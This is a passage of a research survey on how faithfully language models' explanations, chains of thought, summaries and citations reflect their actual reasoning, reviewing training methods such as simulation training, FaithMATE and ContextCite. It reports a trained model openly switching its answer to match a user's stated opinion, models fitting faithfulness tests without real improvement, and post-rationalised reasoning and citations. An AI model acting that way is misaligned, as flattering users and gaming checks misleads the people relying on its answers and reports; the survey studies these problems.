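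*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an attribution method to find the input word with the most influence on an answer, then constructs an example explanation around that word in each of three styles. The model is trained on these examples, which the paper calls "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has a collection of explanations known to be faithful. Any errors in the attribution scores carry over into the examples, and since each example is built around one word, training on them may teach the model to overlook other influences.

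*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a more direct approach based on reinforcement learning. At each step, the system edits a question, records whether the edit changed the model's decision, and checks whether the explanation mentions the edit. The model earns a reward for mentioning an edit that changed the decision or omitting one that didn't. Copying the whole input into the explanation no longer works, because it mentions the irrelevant edits too. But the balance of examples matters, because if only one edit in ten changed the decision, a model that never mentioned any edit would earn the reward 90% of the time.

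One model can explain another model's decision. Reward models output scores without reasons, so *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a separate model to describe in words why one response scored higher than another. The paper tests these descriptions through interventions and uses the results as preference data to train the explainer.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) reports the most detailed results. Hase and Potts reward a chain of thought if it allows another language model, the simulator, to predict how the original model would answer a different version of the question. This is an automated form of forward simulation with a changed input.

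Suppose a question includes the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model reasons, answers B, and then answers the question again without the remark. The simulator reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer without the remark. If the prediction is wrong, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. The model then rewrites its reasoning to mention the remark's influence, with up to ten attempts to write a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

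The reward encourages the model to be open about following the professor, but does not discourage it from doing so. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned that eating the donut was minor and answered no. After training, it still answered no, but it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, and wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

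Such cues influence only a minority of answers, so a simulator could be right most of the time by always predicting that the cue made no difference. Hase and Potts therefore use a score that would be zero in that case:

*G-mean = √(recall × specificity)*

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly classifies. Training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets of logical, ethical and legal questions. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. This is better evidence than a fall in the unfaithfulness rate alone, because a model whose explanations listed every cue as an influence would have caused many false alarms.

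Instructions alone were much less effective. Hase and Potts tried prompts that asked for exhaustive reasoning, gave Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, or described the simulation test. Describing the test helped considerably, which suggests that the model can partly tell when a cue is decisive. But training still scored about 25 points higher than the best prompt with Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model. With gpt-oss-120b, which largely ignores such instructions, longer reasoning barely affected the score.

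A better score does not require longer text, at least when the explanation only needs to acknowledge one cue. In these experiments, pure reinforcement learning, without the rewriting step, increased the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, the average after training was 133 words, and the model scored 81% on cues it had not seen, compared with about 67% without rewriting. Rewriting was also about five times as fast.

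Training was much less effective when the questions changed in more varied ways, for example by asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. Simulator accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from more informative reasoning. On SNLI and one set of ethical questions, the reasoning did become more useful to the simulator. Reading it raised the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before training, and by 2.4 points on SNLI and 3 points on the ethical questions afterwards.

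The method was also less effective for cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. In an experiment with Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts suspect this is because language models generally handle negation poorly.

The difference between cues and varied questions probably reflects how much the explanation has to convey. An explanation can state in one sentence whether the professor's remark was decisive, which is most of what the simulator needs to predict what happens without it. Predicting an answer about a different mixture requires the general principle the model applied. The large gains therefore show that training can make models report specific influences, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes the rest of the reasoning faithful.

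### What each method needs

None of these methods has access to a correct record of the model's process, so each relies on a proxy for what mattered, such as attention scores or a simulator's predictions. Errors in the proxy pass into the explanations, and a test may miss them if it has the same flaw. For example, the feedback and the test may both be based on which words are present, ignoring the roles those words play.

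Most of the methods also rely on short answers. Attribution scores can be added up over a long answer, but a single list of five words would then have to explain every statement in it. Hase and Potts used only two-option questions, so whenever a cue changed an answer, the model was clearly either agreeing or disagreeing with the cue. Free-text critique has the fewest requirements, but it also improved faithfulness the least.

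| Method | Short answer | Reference explanations | Access to weights | Proxy for what mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-TEx (Yuan and colleagues) | Yes, a label | Yes, human explanations for fine-tuning | Yes, to add a layer and retrain | Attention in a label-only model |
| Free-text critique (Wang and Atanasova) | Not for the critique, but needed for the test | No | No | The model's own opinion of its explanation |
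| Important-word feedback (Wang and Atanasova) | Yes, in practice | No | Only for attention or gradients, not for the model's own ratings | Attention, gradients or the model's ratings of words |
| CLUE (Sun and colleagues) | Yes, a verdict with probabilities | Three examples in the prompt | Yes, to read attention and, in one version, to steer it | Attention between phrases |
| Reward for matching mentions to influence (*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*) | Yes, a decision that an edit can change | Not for the reward | Yes, to train the model | Whether the edit changed the decision |
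| Simulation training (Hase and Potts) | Yes, one of two options | No, the model rewrites its own reasoning | Yes, to train the model | A simulator's prediction of another answer |

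## Whether gains in explanation faithfulness carry over to other tasks, styles and measures

If training makes a model explain its answers more faithfully, but the gain disappears when the model explains a different kind of answer, there is little reason to expect the training to make summaries more faithful. Two studies test whether gains carry over when the change is smaller than going from explanations to summaries. The first looks for gains on new tasks and in new styles of explanation, and the second on faithfulness tests that the training did not target.

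### Training on the most influential word

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a chat model built on Llama 2. The models labelled tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset as positive or negative, judged sentence pairs from SNLI, and sorted news headlines from AGNews into four topics.

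To make the training examples, the researchers blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured the effect on the model's answer:

*influence of a word = probability of the answer given the full text − its probability with the word blanked out*

For the tweet "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". An attribution-style explanation names that word. A redaction-style explanation repeats the tweet with the word blanked out, and a counterfactual-style explanation rewrites the tweet so that the answer should change, for example to "I love waking up early". Each model was trained on 50,000 explanations in a single style, along with 10,000 examples from its original training to stop it forgetting other skills.

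An explanation passed if the model changed its answer after the researchers edited the text as the explanation indicated. On tweets, training raised the larger model's pass rate from 14.0% to 25.5% for attribution, from 11.0% to 20.4% for redaction, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for counterfactuals. Pass rates rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training on the correct labels instead rarely helped, so practice at the tasks doesn't explain the gains.

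A pass rate of 25.5% is less poor than it looks, because many tweets contain no single word that decides the answer. With only two labels, if blanking out some single word changes the answer, blanking out the most influential word does too. The constructed attribution examples for the larger model passed 30.4% of the time, so that is roughly the most a one-word explanation could achieve.

### New tasks and new styles

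After training on attribution-style explanations of tweets, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7.2 percentage points on SNLI and 4.4 points on AGNews. Training directly on those tasks raised it by 12.2 and 9.6 points, so training on tweets produced about half the benefit. Models trained in the other two styles struggled on unseen tasks. Those styles require the model to rewrite a text as well as find the influential word, and a good rewrite may depend more on the task.

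Doi and colleagues considered whether the model had just learned a list of emotional words. In explanations that passed the test, it often named words such as "hate" and "can't" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines. This rules out a fixed list, but the model may still have a habit of naming conspicuous words, since a person would guess the same ones.

The researchers also report consistent gains across styles. For example, the larger model got better at blanking out and rewriting words in tweets after learning only to name them. However, they excluded explanations that broke a style's instructions, which sometimes left very few. The model produced 1,291 valid redactions for 5,000 tweets before training and 175 after attribution training, so the new pass rate describes a small and perhaps unusually easy selection of tweets. Four of the 18 cross-style results are based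 on fewer than 50 explanations. The best-supported results, each based on more than 3,000 explanations, are for models that learned to blank out or rewrite words and then had to name them.

Even those results show transfer only between closely related styles, because the same word can provide the answer in all three. A model that has learned to find "hate" only needs to present it differently. The benefit for longer explanations was also uneven. When the models could choose how many words to use, only the attribution style improved consistently in comparisons between explanations of equal length.

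### Training towards one test and scoring on six

Doi and colleagues used the same kind of test throughout, so their results can't show whether the trained models would also do better on a different one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied this directly with a procedure they call FaithMATE:

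1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question.
2. One faithfulness test scores them, and the researchers keep the best and the worst.
3. They train the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst.
4. The trained model writes new chains, which the researchers score on six tests.

Four of the tests alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, planting a mistake, replacing it with dots or rewording it. In the first three, the reasoning scores higher if the alteration makes the original answer less likely. Rewording should preserve the meaning, so in that test the reasoning scores higher if the answer stays stable. The fifth test is CC-SHAP, which was too slow to use for training. The sixth is the unlearning test, scored here by the share of reasoning steps whose removal changes the answer.

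The researchers used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). The three models, two question sets and two training methods gave 12 training runs for each target test. The table shows how many of the 12 improved on each test.

| Trained towards | Cutting short | Planted mistake | Dots | Rewording | CC-SHAP | Unlearning |
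|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Planted mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Dots | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewording | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

When the researchers trained towards one of the four tests that alter the reasoning, scores on the other three improved in 96 of 144 cases, or two thirds. About half would improve by chance if training had no effect on the other tests, so this is modest evidence of transfer. In the thesis that includes the study, Sun writes that such gains "do not usually transfer to each other", but the counts only support calling the transfer inconsistent. For instance, training towards planted mistakes improved the rewording score in only 4 of 12 runs.

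The average changes were small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.04 on tests scored from −1 to 1. For two of the six combinations of model and dataset, Sun and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for all 50 scores each. Of these 100 intervals, 71 are entirely above zero, 15 are entirely below and 14 include zero. The declines are therefore unlikely to result only from the choice of test questions, but the intervals don't reflect how much the results would vary between training runs.

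CC-SHAP rose in 54 of 60 runs, but often by only about 0.01, and one model had scored 0.98 out of 1 before training. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compared attribution scores for more than 85,000 decisions and their explanations, and found that rank correlation separated good explanations from bad ones better than cosine similarity, the measure CC-SHAP uses. A small rise in CC-SHAP is therefore weak evidence of better explanations.

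### Unlearning as a training target

Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning test is the most reliable target for broad improvement. Training towards it improved the other scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The LogiQA count excludes a Llama run that did badly on every test that alters the reasoning. The researchers kept the four corresponding Llama runs for the other targets, although three of them also scored worse on most of these tests.

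With the missing run included, as in the table, the unlearning target improved the other scores in 48 of 60 cases, the rewording target in 49, and the remaining targets in 40 to 45. Unlearning therefore did better than three of the targets but not better than rewording. It also takes about 20 minutes to score one chain, compared with about five seconds for rewording.

Training towards the dots test, which takes 0.04 seconds, produced on average about 80% of the improvement in the unlearning score that direct training did, but results differed between models. With Gemma on LogiQA, training towards the dots test clearly lowered the unlearning score under both training methods.

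To explain why unlearning gains spread, the researchers note that about 95% of the chains chosen for their unlearning scores also counted as faithful on the tests that alter the reasoning. But any score above zero on those tests counted as faithful, which is a lenient threshold. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of all sampled chains that scored above zero.

### Merging models

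If each test measures something different, merging models trained towards different tests might produce one that does well on all of them. Sun and colleagues tried this by adding together the parameter changes from two training runs. On OpenBookQA, they merged the Llama models trained towards the cutting-short and dots tests. The merged model scored 0.376 on the cutting-short test, compared with 0.121 for the original model and 0.148 and 0.167 for the two trained models.

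Rewording was the exception, as all 18 merged models did worse on it than the original models, including the nine that had a component trained towards rewording. The merged models' answers had apparently become more sensitive to any change in the written reasoning, even one that preserved its meaning. Such a model would do well on the three tests that reward a changed answer, but someone who wants faithful reasoning would not want the answer to depend on exact wording.

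### Different properties or fitted tests

If two tests reliably measure the same property, training that improves the property should raise both scores. When one score rises and the other falls, the tests may measure different properties, or the training may have fitted the model to one test without improving the property that test is meant to measure. Noise could also explain the difference, especially when the changes are this small.

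Sun and colleagues favour the first explanation, and two findings support it. The rewording test rewards stability while the others reward sensitivity, so they clearly measure different things. The tests also disagreed widely when Parcalabescu and Frank compared them on models that hadn't been trained to do well on any of them, so training can't be the only cause.

There are also signs that training fitted the chains to a particular test. Among the chains whose scores rose most after training, eight had large gains only on the planted-mistake test. Training had mainly shortened these chains, from an average of 899 characters to 730, while preserving the core reasoning. A single mistake makes up more of a shorter chain, which could raise the score even if the model relies on its reasoning no more than before.

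Scores that rise together also don't prove that the explanations have become more faithful. The three tests that reward sensitivity measure how far the probability of the original answer drops, and that probability has further to drop when the model is more confident. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run, so the models may well have become more confident. Many of the shared gains came from chains that agreed better with their answers. In one case, the model had argued for dry brake pads but answered that a wheel with wet brake pads would stop a car quicker. After training, it gave the same wrong answer and supported it with the false claim that water increases friction. Its score on the cutting-short test rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning could be faithful, but it could also be a more consistent rationalisation.

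How developers should train models depends on which of these explanations is right. If the tests measure different properties, developers could train towards several at once. If training instead fits the model to the tests themselves, adding more tests may just give it more to fit, and developers would need to keep some tests out of training to learn whether anything had improved.

One way to distinguish the explanations is to change the details of a test but keep its purpose. In FaithMATE, a second model plants each mistake by replacing one word with its opposite. Researchers could score the trained models on other mistakes, such as wrong numbers or false facts. If the gain disappeared, the training had probably fitted the original kind of mistake. If the gain persisted but the rewording score stayed low, the two tests would appear to measure different properties. Repeating each training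 run several times would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

Comparing the tests before and after training would also help. If two tests ranked the original model's chains similarly but the trained model's chains differently, that would suggest that training had fitted the model to one of the tests. If the rankings already differed before training, a better explanation would be that the tests measure different properties or that one of them is unreliable.

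These comparisons still wouldn't show which test is right. To find out, researchers need cases in which they know what produced the answer. Sun and colleagues report that Zaman and Srivastava edited models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains, then checked whether a test ranked the faithful one higher. A similar check on models trained to score well on each test would show whether higher scores came with more accurate accounts of how the model reached its answer. Sun and colleagues caution that the labels in such experiments depend on the task and the intervention, so a test that succeeds on edited models might fail on ordinary ones.

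## Applying the methods to summaries

The tests and methods for explanations work with an answer and a text that is supposed to account for it. A summariser produces only one text, which researchers want to understand and readers want to use.

### Inserting a word into an article

Suppose a newspaper reports that a judge was fined £500 for driving at 52 miles per hour past a school. A model summarises the article as "A judge was fined £500 for speeding." To run the counterfactual test, a researcher inserts "retired" before "judge", and the model now writes "A driver was fined £500 for speeding past a school." The insertion evidently affected the summary, perhaps because a retired judge's former job is less newsworthy. The new summary doesn't contain "retired", so the test counts it as unfaithful, even though everything in it agrees with the edited article.

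If an explanation omitted "retired", it would leave out something that led to the model's answer. The summary has no separate answer to explain, and it gives no reason for describing the woman as a driver. The researcher could ask the model why it left out her job, and a faithful reply should mention that she is retired, but that would test an explanation of the summary rather than the summary itself.

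Mentioning the word "retired" isn't enough to make a summary good either. A copy of the whole article would pass the test, and so would "A retired judge was jailed for speeding", although nobody was jailed. Omitting the word is sometimes a fault, for example if the article also discusses whether serving judges should lose their posts for such offences and the summary calls the woman "a judge". Telling a harmless omission from a misleading one requires comparing what the summary implies with what the article reports, which is a check of source faithfulness.

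### Reliance on the source

A more useful test is to change a fact in the article that the summary reports, rather than add a detail that a summary may leave out. The researcher chooses a fact that the model probably knows from training. If the summary changes to match, the model relied on the article for that fact, and if the summary keeps the old fact, the model relied on parametric memory.

Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, ran this test on BART and PEGASUS, two fairly small summarisation models. They looked for names that the underlying language model seemed to know already and replaced each one throughout its article with another name of the same type. They then calculated:

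*gap = probability of the original name given the original article − probability of the new name given the edited article*

Both probabilities are for the point in a human-written summary where the name appears. If the model gives the original name a probability of 0.90 and the new name 0.17, the gap is 0.73. A model that followed both articles equally well would have a gap of 0.

The table gives the results for PEGASUS on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. QuestEval is an automatic score for how well a summary agrees with its article, here measured on unedited articles.

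| Training | QuestEval (higher is better) | Gap after the swap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.94 | 0.734 |
| Contrastive learning | 33.27 | 0.727 |
| Filtered training data | 33.49 | 0.681 |
| Contrastive learning with edited articles added | 33.26 | 0.132 |

Contrastive learning, which trains a model to distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, slightly improved agreement with ordinary articles but barely affected reliance on them. When Song and colleagues added edited articles equal to 10% of the training data, the gap fell by more than four fifths, while agreement with ordinary articles stayed the same. Two summarisers can therefore look equally faithful on ordinary articles but differ greatly in how much they depend on them. The model's memory usually agrees with an ordinary article, so a summary written from either will look faithful.

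The size of the improvement warrants some caution because the added articles contained the same kind of swap as the test. The researchers also selected test cases in which the underlying model struggled with the new name, so a gap of 0.73 isn't typical of names in a summary.

One of their examples shows another difficulty, which is that an edited article can contradict itself. The researchers took an article about a Canadian woman arrested in Turkey for insulting the president and replaced "Turkey" with "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland. The edited article still mentioned the Turkish town of Kars and President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Three of the baseline summaries still named Turkey, and a fourth mentioned both places and referred to "the president of the Portballintrae province". Naming Turkey might show that the model ignored the edit, but a careful human reader could also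 infer Turkey from the remaining clues, so the results are easier to interpret when the edit leaves no such contradictions.

A summary of the edited article might also name no country. Song and colleagues report the share of summaries that include the new name without the old one, so summaries that name no country are grouped with those that keep the old name. Counting the two separately would be better, since a summary that names no country may still be faithful to the article.

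Evidence about newer models comes mainly from tasks other than summarization. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that language models often used only their parametric knowledge on reasoning problems that required them to combine it with new information. Simple fine-tuning did not reliably fix this and often damaged the models' existing knowledge. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents with fictitious ones built from the same templates. The structure of the documents and the logic of the questions stay the same, so a difference in difficulty can't explain a gap in performance. Models did worse on the fictitious versions. Researchers could use the same pairs of documents to test summaries instead of answers to questions.

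### Tracing a summary to its source

Researchers can also study where a summary came from without inventing new facts. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) compared three versions of BART at each word of a summary: the summariser with the article, the summariser without it, and the original language model without it. If all three predicted similar next words, the article had made little difference.

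On XSum, 17.6% of word choices fell into this group, and 69.6% clearly needed the article. Most of the rest fell between the two categories. The 17.6% is less worrying than it seems because nearly half of those words were prepositions and determiners, such as "of" and "the", and others completed familiar names, such as "Nations" after "United".

In a smaller group of cases (2.1%), the summariser could predict the word without the article but the original language model could not, which suggests that the summariser had memorised the word from training summaries. For instance, about 0.5% of XSum summaries begin with a stock phrase about a series of letters from African journalists, and the summariser had learned to reproduce it.

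A model can need the article to generate a fact that the article doesn't state. One of their examples is another article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign for mayor of London. When the summary so far was "David", the model gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.01 with none of the article as input and 0.90 with only the word "minister". The article provided the clue that the sentence was about a minister, but Cameron's surname must have come from the model's memory.

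A model can also use the right sentences and get their meaning wrong. From two sentences in an article about the rider Charlotte Dujardin, the model wrote that she was retiring after the Olympics, but it was her horse that was retiring. Tracing the summary's words to their source correctly identifies the sentences the model used, even though the summary is false.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a way to trace whole statements. Their method has four steps:

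1. Have the model summarise the article, and choose a sentence of the summary to trace.
2. Make several shortened copies of the article, each with a random set of sentences removed.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability that the model would write the chosen sentence.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from which article sentences remain.

The formula uses log-odds, a rescaled probability that can take any value:

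*log-odds of the summary sentence = baseline + the sum of the scores of the article sentences that remain*

Suppose the baseline is −3, and two article sentences about the judge's fine have scores of 4 and 1. With both present, the log-odds are 2, a probability of 88%. Without the first, they are −2, or 12%. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting procedure favours formulas in which most scores are zero, which keeps the number of copies small. In one example, the researchers used 32 copies to score 98 sentences.

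The obvious alternative, leave-one-out, removes one sentence at a time and needs a separate run for each. It can also undervalue repeated information. If two sentences report the same fine, removing only one may change nothing, so both score about zero. Random removal sometimes takes out both, and the formula then gives each roughly half the credit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, including CNN/DailyMail, whose news articles the models had to summarise. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the probability of the output fell, much like the comprehensiveness test for highlights. With only 32 copies, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. The attention-based scores came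 close with Llama but did badly with Phi, which is a reason for caution about explanation methods that rely on attention.

If every article sentence has a low score, the model may have written the statement from memory. But it may also have copied the statement from earlier in the summary, which the calculation keeps in place. If the first sentence of a summary reports the judge's fine and the third repeats it, the model could be copying its own first sentence. The article would then score low for the third sentence, even though the fine came from the article.

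Later work traces text in finer detail or with less computation. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores individual tokens with Shapley values. On QuoteSum, a dataset whose summaries mark which passage each short answer comes from, it identified the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama-3, compared with 83.9% for a rival method. CNN/DailyMail lacks these marks, so the paper measures the drop in probability there instead. The QuoteSum result shows that a method finds the passage containing an answer, while the drop in probability shows that it finds text the model used.

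*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to estimate all the leave-one-out scores at once. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to separate information the model took from a document from information it already had. It discards negative scores and converts the rest into shares of the total. With four passages, a passage counts as real support if its share is at least a quarter, and otherwise as something the model already knew. The result depends heavily on how the passages compare with each other. If the scores are 8, 1, 1 and 0, only the first passage counts as support, even if the second and third also mattered. If the model wrote almost everything from memory, the passage with the largest positive score would still count as support, however small that score was.

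Tracing support is simpler because it doesn't involve the summariser. *Where did you get that?* (2025) uses a separate model to find source sentences that imply each sentence of a summary. Like ContextCite, it removes sentences from documents, but it then recalculates how well the remaining text supports a fixed summary, whereas ContextCite finds out what the summariser would have written without them. An analyst who wants to check a figure may need only to trace its support.

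### Feeding influential text back to the summariser

Since attribution works on summaries, it could also drive a feedback loop like Wang and Atanasova's, which gave models a list of important words to include in their explanations. Suppose the first draft is "A judge was jailed for speeding", and the most influential words in the article are "judge", "fined", "£500" and "school". If told to include these words, the model might write "A judge was jailed and fined £500 for speeding past a school." The revision covers more of the article, but the feedback doesn't show that "jailed" is false.

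Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, tried something similar with sentences instead of words. They used ContextCite to find up to 30 sentences that most influenced a model's summary. They then gave the model the document again, along with these sentences and an instruction to focus only on them. The model did not see its first summary, so it was not simply repeating that summary's errors.

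For comparison, they also chose the sentences in two other ways. LexRank compares the document's sentences with one another and picks the most central ones, regardless of what the summariser did. In the other method, the model itself wrote out the key sentences. The documents were US government reports from GovReport and meeting transcripts from QMSum. The table shows FactScore, the percentage of individual facts in a summary that GPT-4o-mini judged the document to support.

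| Model and documents | No highlights | ContextCite | LexRank | Model's own highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, reports | 78.80 | 76.87 | 77.13 | 83.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, reports | 89.99 | 88.34 | 88.65 | 91.07 |
| Llama3.1-8B, meetings | 71.62 | 69.75 | 70.93 | 76.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, meetings | 81.57 | 79.42 | 81.73 | 86.28 |

Feeding back the most influential sentences lowered the share of supported facts by about two points in all four cases. Overlap with human summaries rose in three of the four. This fits the prediction that the loop would improve coverage without removing false statements, although similar wording also raises overlap. SummaC, a second measure of agreement with the document, fits the prediction less well, since it rose by 6 and 8 points on the government reports and fell slightly on the meetings.

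The comparison with LexRank is more useful because it tests whether information about the model's process helped. LexRank's sentences led to higher scores than ContextCite's in all four cases, on both FactScore and SummaC. Some of the differences are tiny, but there is no sign that information about what had influenced the model made its next summary more accurate.

The model's own highlights did best on FactScore, possibly because they weren't always exact quotations. In the meetings, the model often turned a remark into a clear statement of who had proposed what, while many sentences from ContextCite were uninformative out of context. ContextCite was also slow, taking about 10 hours for 300 government reports with Qwen3-8B. With the model's own highlights, the whole process took an hour or less.

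### Training against unsupported statements

A more direct way to remove false statements is to mark them and train the model not to write them. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarise news articles and chat conversations. GPT-4o then marked any words or phrases that the source didn't support. This produced 111,897 training examples, 43% of which contained at least one marked phrase.

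They compared three ways of using the marks. In each, a number ε between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the bad examples, and the good examples get the remaining weight. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to a marked token, the first two methods minimise these penalties:

*gradient ascent: ε × log p*

*unlikelihood training: −ε × log(1 − p)*

Both penalties fall as the marked token becomes less likely, but only the gradient ascent penalty keeps falling substantially once the token is rare. Reducing *p* from 1% to 0.1% lowers log *p* from −4.6 to −6.9, so gradient ascent keeps pushing the token down. The same change lowers −log(1 − *p*) only from 0.010 to 0.001, so unlikelihood training has little further effect on the token. This probably explains why gradient ascent worked only with a weight of 0.01, and why larger weights could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text.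 Unlikelihood training still helped with a weight of 0.7.

The third method, task vector negation, doesn't use the marked phrases individually. It trains one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones, then combines the changes in their parameters:

*new model = original + (1 − ε) × change from good summaries − ε × change from bad summaries*

In one of the conversations, Pam asks Robert to collect balloons from a store, and he tells her to text him the address. A model trained only on good summaries wrote that Robert helped "by providing the address of the store". After unlikelihood training, it correctly reported that he had asked for the address. After task vector negation, it wrote that Pam had provided the address, which she hadn't yet done.

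Unlikelihood training did better than training on the good summaries alone in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, raising consistency, as rated by GPT-4o, by 0.06 to 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Task vector negation did slightly better than unlikelihood training for the largest model on conversations (4.76 against 4.75, up from 4.58), but it made the smallest model worse on all three datasets.

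GPT-4o both marked the training examples and gave these scores, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever GPT-4o marks as an error. A separate automatic measure, AlignScore, also rose in all 12 cases after unlikelihood training, so this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. A third measure, BARTScore, often fell, but Huang and colleagues suspect it is unsuitable here because it is based on token probabilities, which the training deliberately lowers. They did not validate GPT-4o's marks thoroughly. They also did not measure how much important content the summaries covered, so the scores might not reveal whether a model avoided errors by writing vaguer summaries.

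Reinforcement learning can serve the same goal, using a reward instead of marked phrases. In RL4F, a 2023 method that Huang and colleagues describe, one model critiques a summary and the summariser uses the critique to revise it. The critic's reward depends on the revised summary's score on a summarisation metric. The choice of metric matters because a critic rewarded for similarity to human summaries may not learn to find false statements. Another 2023 method, which Song and colleagues cite, uses a reward closer to source faithfulness, based on textual entailment (roughly, whether the document implies the summary).

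### Shared techniques and different targets

Methods for summaries and explanations share several parts. G-TEx uses attribution to choose words for an explanation, and Du and colleagues use it to choose sentences for a summary. The critic in RL4F serves a similar purpose to the free-text critique that Wang and Atanasova tested, but it is trained on the results of its feedback. Sun and colleagues trained on pairs of better and worse chains of thought, and the same approach should also work for summaries. Huang and colleagues have suitable examples but leave this kind of preference training to future work.

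The methods differ in how researchers decide which output is better. GPT-4o can mark an unsupported phrase in a summary by reading the summary and the article, but Hase and Potts had to rerun each question without the cue to tell whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

Song and colleagues' training on edited articles partly combines the two approaches. The correct summary is still the one that agrees with its document, but the model can't produce it by recalling the usual fact, so it has to use the document. This makes the model rely more on the source without requiring the summary to describe how the model wrote it.

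None of the studies described here takes a method designed to make explanations faithful, applies it to summaries and measures process faithfulness. Du and colleagues come closest, since they fed a model's own attributions back to it, but they judged the new summaries by how well these agreed with the document and with human summaries.

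## Applying the methods to answers with citations

Citations usually convey something about how a model wrote its answer, which summaries seldom do. The tests and methods developed for explanations should therefore suit cited answers better than summaries, as long as researchers can establish where an answer came from.

### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

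1. The document is one that the system retrieved and gave to the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally influenced the statement.

The first condition excludes systems that write an answer and only then search for a document to cite. Their citations may be correct, but the model can't have based its answer on a document retrieved later. The second condition is citation correctness. The third is what makes a citation informative about the model's process.

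In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes its answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model recalls the answer from training and then cites document 1 because it agrees, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. If the model recalls the answer and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalised and wrong. A careful reader can catch the error in the third case, but the first two cases produce the same text.

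### Influence without support

Suppose the model is about equally likely to answer Berlin or Bonn, the former West German capital. The document about Berlin's night-life makes Berlin more likely, so the model answers Berlin and cites that document. The citation accurately reports what influenced the answer, but the document doesn't support the answer.

Wallat and colleagues include such a case among their scenarios, and their definition classes it as unfaithful because it fails the second condition. But when they list the qualities of a good citation, they describe a faithful one as reflecting the process that led to the answer, as this citation does. By that description it would count as faithful, as would any explanation that accurately reported a poor reason.

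Citation faithfulness in their sense therefore combines process faithfulness with support. A single score for it would be low both for a model that misreads the documents it uses and for one that ignores its documents, but developers would have to fix these problems differently. They would have to make the first model read more accurately and give the second some incentive to use its documents. Reporting support and influence separately would show which problem a system has.

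### Two sufficient causes

The case where memory and document agree is harder. Suppose the model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and document 1 also states it. If a researcher removes the document, the model still answers "Berlin", which suggests that the document had no influence. But if the model could forget the fact, it would presumably still answer "Berlin" from the document, and the same reasoning would show that its memory had no influence either, leaving the answer with no cause.

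Philosophers call this overdetermination. A standard example is two stones that hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The window would still have broken if only one stone had hit it, but it would be odd to conclude that neither stone broke it.

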